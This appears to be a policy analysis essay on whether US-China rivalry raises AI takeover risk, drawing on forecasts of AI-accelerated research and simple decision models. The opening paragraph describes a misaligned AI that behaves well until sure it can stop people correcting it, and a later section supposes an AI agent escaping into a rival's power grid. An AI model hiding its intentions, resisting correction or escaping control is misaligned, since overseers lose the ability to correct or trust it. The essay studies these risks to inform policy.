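Finally, a misaligned AI system could become strong enough to stop people from correcting it, however well Washington and Beijing got on. This deadline could pass without anyone noticing, since the system would have reason to behave well until it was sure of winning.

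Governments need the answer far enough before the earliest of these dates to act on it. If they will lose their influence in 36 months and an agreement takes 12 months to negotiate, they need to know within 24 months whether rivalry raises or lowers the risk on balance.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself, also with great uncertainty. People still do most of the research, with AI assisting.

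Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Part of the progress comes from extra computing power, so better algorithms would have to arrive 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so if labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find, which leads Cotra to a rough estimate of 10 times. Anthropic's staff reported an average of about 12 times, but METR treats their informal polls as very weak evidence, so they add little support to Cotra's estimate.

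Cotra writes that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term roughly means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both happened in 2027, they would be less than a year apart.

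These forecasts have changed a great deal. In December 2025 the same group, the AI Futures Project, moved its prediction for superintelligence back to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had brought forward his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group reported that in August his colleague Brendan Halstead still gave coding automation only a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030. Even in the group's most aggressive forecast at that time, an acceleration as large as the one the group now infers from METR's report had less than a 4% chance.

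The forecasters may have finally seen the decisive evidence, but their last model failed within three months, which is a reason not to be very confident in its replacement. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary, though their new forecast doesn't rest on a single model. Simpler extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. These methods overlap, however, since several rely on data from Anthropic and most assume that recent trends will continue.

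METR's own doubts are a reason for caution. Infobae reports that METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress, but it wasn't confident of this and had changed its mind several times during the study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't judge the matter independently.

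The length of takeoff is even less certain. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable targets was about 65% as fast as in their scenario *AI 2027*. They calculated that, at that rate, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. In August, Halstead's forecast allowed for takeoffs lasting several years, but gave a 25% chance to hidden delays that would make takeoff last at least six months.

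All of the group's recent forecasts describe development without a deliberate slowdown, so they are better guides to how soon the deadline could come than to when it will come. Waiting may not make the date clearer. The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should reduce uncertainty on average, but that uncertainty "could easily go up".

### How long a measurement takes

Comparing testing windows after Chinese and American releases shows how long an answer could take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the windows have a standard deviation of 10 days in both groups and that the true averages differ by 5 days. Suppose also that laboratories make 20 suitable releases a year, half in each group, that the releases are independent, and that the measured average difference is normally distributed.

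A conventional study would accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and would want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of releases it needs in each group is

$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\times 10^2\times 2.80^2}{5^2}\approx 63,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\delta$ the true difference. Two groups of 63 make 126 releases, which would take a little over six years. A study that began in December 2026 would end in 2033.

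A government that has to choose a policy anyway may not need such strong proof. It might only want a 90% chance that the measured difference points in the right direction. That requires

$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2(1.28)^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\times 10^2\times 1.28^2}{5^2}\approx 13.1,$$

or 14 releases in each group. Laboratories would make all 28 in about 17 months, so the study would end in spring 2028.

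Under the lower standard, the study will favor one direction even if rivalry makes no difference to testing, and which direction it favors will be a matter of chance. If the true difference is 2 days instead of 5, the study will get the direction right only 70% of the time. The calculation also assumes that releases are independent, which is optimistic because several laboratories may hurry to respond to the same Chinese model. If they respond in groups of four, and the testing windows within each group have a correlation of 0.2, the study needs 23 releases on each side and takes 28 months.

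More frequent releases would shorten the study. But if laboratories release models twice as often because AI is speeding up their research, the deadline for an answer is probably getting closer too.

A correct result would also settle only whether rivalry shortens tests, not the net sign.

### What waiting costs

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that rivalry raises takeover risk. Easing rivalry would then lower the risk by 4 percentage points if she is right and raise it by 4 if she is wrong. These numbers are invented too. Easing rivalry now would lower the risk on average by

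$$0.7\times 4-0.3\times 4=1.6\text{ points}.$$

If she knew the answer for certain, she would ease rivalry only if it raised the risk, for an average gain of $0.7\times 4=2.8$ points. Knowing for certain today is therefore worth an extra 1.2 points.

Now suppose that governments' influence over the outcome fades evenly to zero over 36 months. After $t$ months, perfect knowledge is worth $2.8(1-t/36)$. Waiting for it is better than easing rivalry now only if

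$$2.8\left(1-\frac{t}{36}\right)>1.6,\quad\text{which means}\quad t<15.4.$$

Waiting is worthwhile only if perfect knowledge arrives within about 15 months. The 17-month study would finish too late, even if a result about testing could settle whether rivalry raises or lowers the risk overall. The study's answer would also be wrong 10% of the time. That error rate lowers the answer's value to 2.4 points if it arrives immediately, and shortens the longest worthwhile wait to 12 months.

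For an analyst who leans towards thinking that rivalry raises the risk, the general limit is

$$t<D\,\frac{1-p}{p},$$

where $D$ is the number of months until influence runs out and $p$ is the probability that rivalry raises the risk. The 4 points have cancelled out, so larger stakes don't justify a longer wait. Confidence matters much more. With 36 months of influence left, someone who is 55% sure can afford to wait 29 months, but someone who is 90% sure can afford only 4. An analyst who thinks rivalry probably lowers the risk has no reason to ease it in the meantime, so she loses nothing by waiting.

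The even decline is a simplification. If government influence halves every 12 months, an analyst who is 70% sure should wait less than 10 months. If it stays at full strength for 30 months and then collapses, she can wait for most of that time. The forecasts of automated research don't show which pattern is more realistic, because they give dates for AI milestones but not for the loss of government influence.

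### Why past evidence may not transfer

The calculation assumes that the answer stays the same over time. But rivalry might lower the risk while AI is weak and raise it once AI is strong, even if governments and companies behave the same way throughout.

In the earlier invented case, rivalry shortens testing by 10 days, delays AI by 3 months and raises the risk by 0.5 points overall. We can assume that case describes models far more capable than today's. Today's models could hardly take over, so each lost day of testing might add only 0.05 points to the risk, and each month of delay might remove 0.3. The same 10 days and 3 months would then lower the risk by 0.4 points.

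Delay can also become less useful, or even harmful. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, from the danger of keeping an existing model in use, which builds up month by month. A chip shortage that arrives before any model is dangerous gives safety researchers more time and does little harm. The same shortage a few years later might leave people relying for longer on a dangerous model that nobody had learned to fix.

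Records from 2024 and 2025 are a particularly uncertain guide because AI did little of the research then and a small lead mattered less. If METR is right about Anthropic, that period is already ending.

Researchers could learn the most from events that are rare and dangerous, such as an AI agent from one bloc escaping into the other bloc's power grid, or a state sabotaging its rival's largest data centre. If such an event has a 10% chance each year, the chance of seeing one within three years is only 27%. The event might also change what researchers hoped to measure. For example, a war that destroyed chip plants would change both the amount of rivalry and the deadline. Near misses are safer to study, but governments often keep them secret.

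### Two dilemmas about early action

Similar problems arise with other technologies. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes a "dilemma of control". People can't predict a technology's social effects early in its development, and by the time the effects are apparent, society and the economy may depend on it too heavily for anyone to control it easily.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

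Collingridge recommended keeping decisions about technology flexible or reversible, so that people could correct their mistakes, rather than trying to predict better. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* objects that this risks acting only after the harm is done. The objection is especially serious for AI takeover, which by definition people can't reverse. However, a government can reverse a policy before a takeover happens, so flexibility is useful, but only until the decision deadline.

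The evidence dilemma may also make waiting look more neutral than it is. While governments wait, export controls stay in force, companies build chip plants to get round them and armies set up new commands. An analyst who thinks rivalry is 70% likely to raise the risk, but chooses to wait, is accepting a policy she believes is probably harmful. Governments can also get evidence sooner by ordering companies to hand over records they already have.

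### Acting without the answer

#### Reversible steps

In the earlier example, a government could ease rivalry now, continue the 17-month study and return to the old policy if the result counted against easing. The table assumes that the effects of easing build up evenly over the 36 months and that a reversal immediately stops any further effects.

| Policy | Average reduction in takeover risk (invented numbers) |
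|---|---|
| Ease rivalry now, for good | 1.6 points |
| Wait 17 months for a perfect answer | 1.5 points |
| Wait 17 months for an answer that is 90% reliable | 1.3 points |
| Ease now, and reverse after 17 months if the 90% reliable answer is that rivalry lowers the risk | 2.0 points |

Few real policies can be reversed so completely. The United States can't recall chips that a Chinese company has already installed, but it could order a data centre to stop renting computing power to that company. Rental would therefore be easier to withdraw, although the company would keep any models it had trained in the meantime. November's chip rule restricts rental, so it closes off one of the more reversible ways to relax export controls. Joint inspections are partly reversible, because a government can end them but the inspectors will still know what they saw.

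Officials also tend to defend policies they have already adopted. An expiry date would help. If a measure ended after 12 months unless the government renewed it, officials would have to look at new evidence.

#### Measures that help either way

Some measures lower the risk whether or not rivalry raises it. Faster detection of escaped agents is one, and independent evaluators inside laboratories are probably another. Suppose such a measure would reliably remove 1 point of risk. Easing rivalry would remove $4(2p-1)$ points on average, where $p$ is the analyst's probability that rivalry raises the risk. This exceeds 1 only if $p$ is above 62.5%. Politicians could do both, but if they have time for only one, the reliable measure is better when $p$ is below that level.

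Protection against theft is harder to classify, because it also weakens deterrence by sabotage. But the need for it may be growing. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the model itself, if an American company built one soon.

They recommend an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, as the ideal response. A pause could postpone the deadline. If it extended the period of influence from 36 months to 48, the longest wait worth making for perfect knowledge would rise from about 15 months to almost 21. But companies that paused would probably release fewer models, so a study of testing windows would take longer. Competitors would also have to join, and rivalry may make it harder to get China to agree.

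#### Thresholds fixed in advance

Governments and companies can decide now what they will do if a measurement reaches a certain level. This saves time later and makes it harder to explain away unwelcome evidence.

Anthropic has tried something similar. Its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, Anthropic reaches the threshold when capabilities improve, or the company expects them to improve, twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in the documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

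The disagreement is understandable because METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times includes values on both sides of the threshold. If progress was unusually slow in METR's comparison period, the acceleration over Anthropic's best earlier pace would be smaller. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by 15 July, though METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low.

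A threshold for policy on rivalry should specify the comparison period, who judges whether it has been met, and what happens if the evidence is unclear. For example, Washington and Beijing might agree that if an outside evaluator judged it more than 50% likely that AI had doubled a laboratory's progress, both governments would send technical experts to a meeting within 30 days. They could do this without first agreeing on whether their rivalry was dangerous.

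#### Better data

METR had about 11 weeks of unusual access to Anthropic, yet outsiders still can't check much of its reasoning. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that revealing what drives the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This concern is reasonable, since publishing the details could intensify a race, but it applies much less to dates. A laboratory can disclose when evaluators received a model and when its engineers began to rely on it without explaining how it trained the model.

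The dates could also make a long study unnecessary. If laboratories make 20 suitable releases a year, they already have records of about 60 from the past three years, or 30 in each group. Under the earlier assumptions, that many releases would give a 97% chance of finding the right direction, and researchers could finish the analysis within weeks. A government could require companies to send their records to a trusted third party that published only averages. AI did less of the research when the older records were made, so researchers should also analyse the latest year separately to check whether the pattern is changing.
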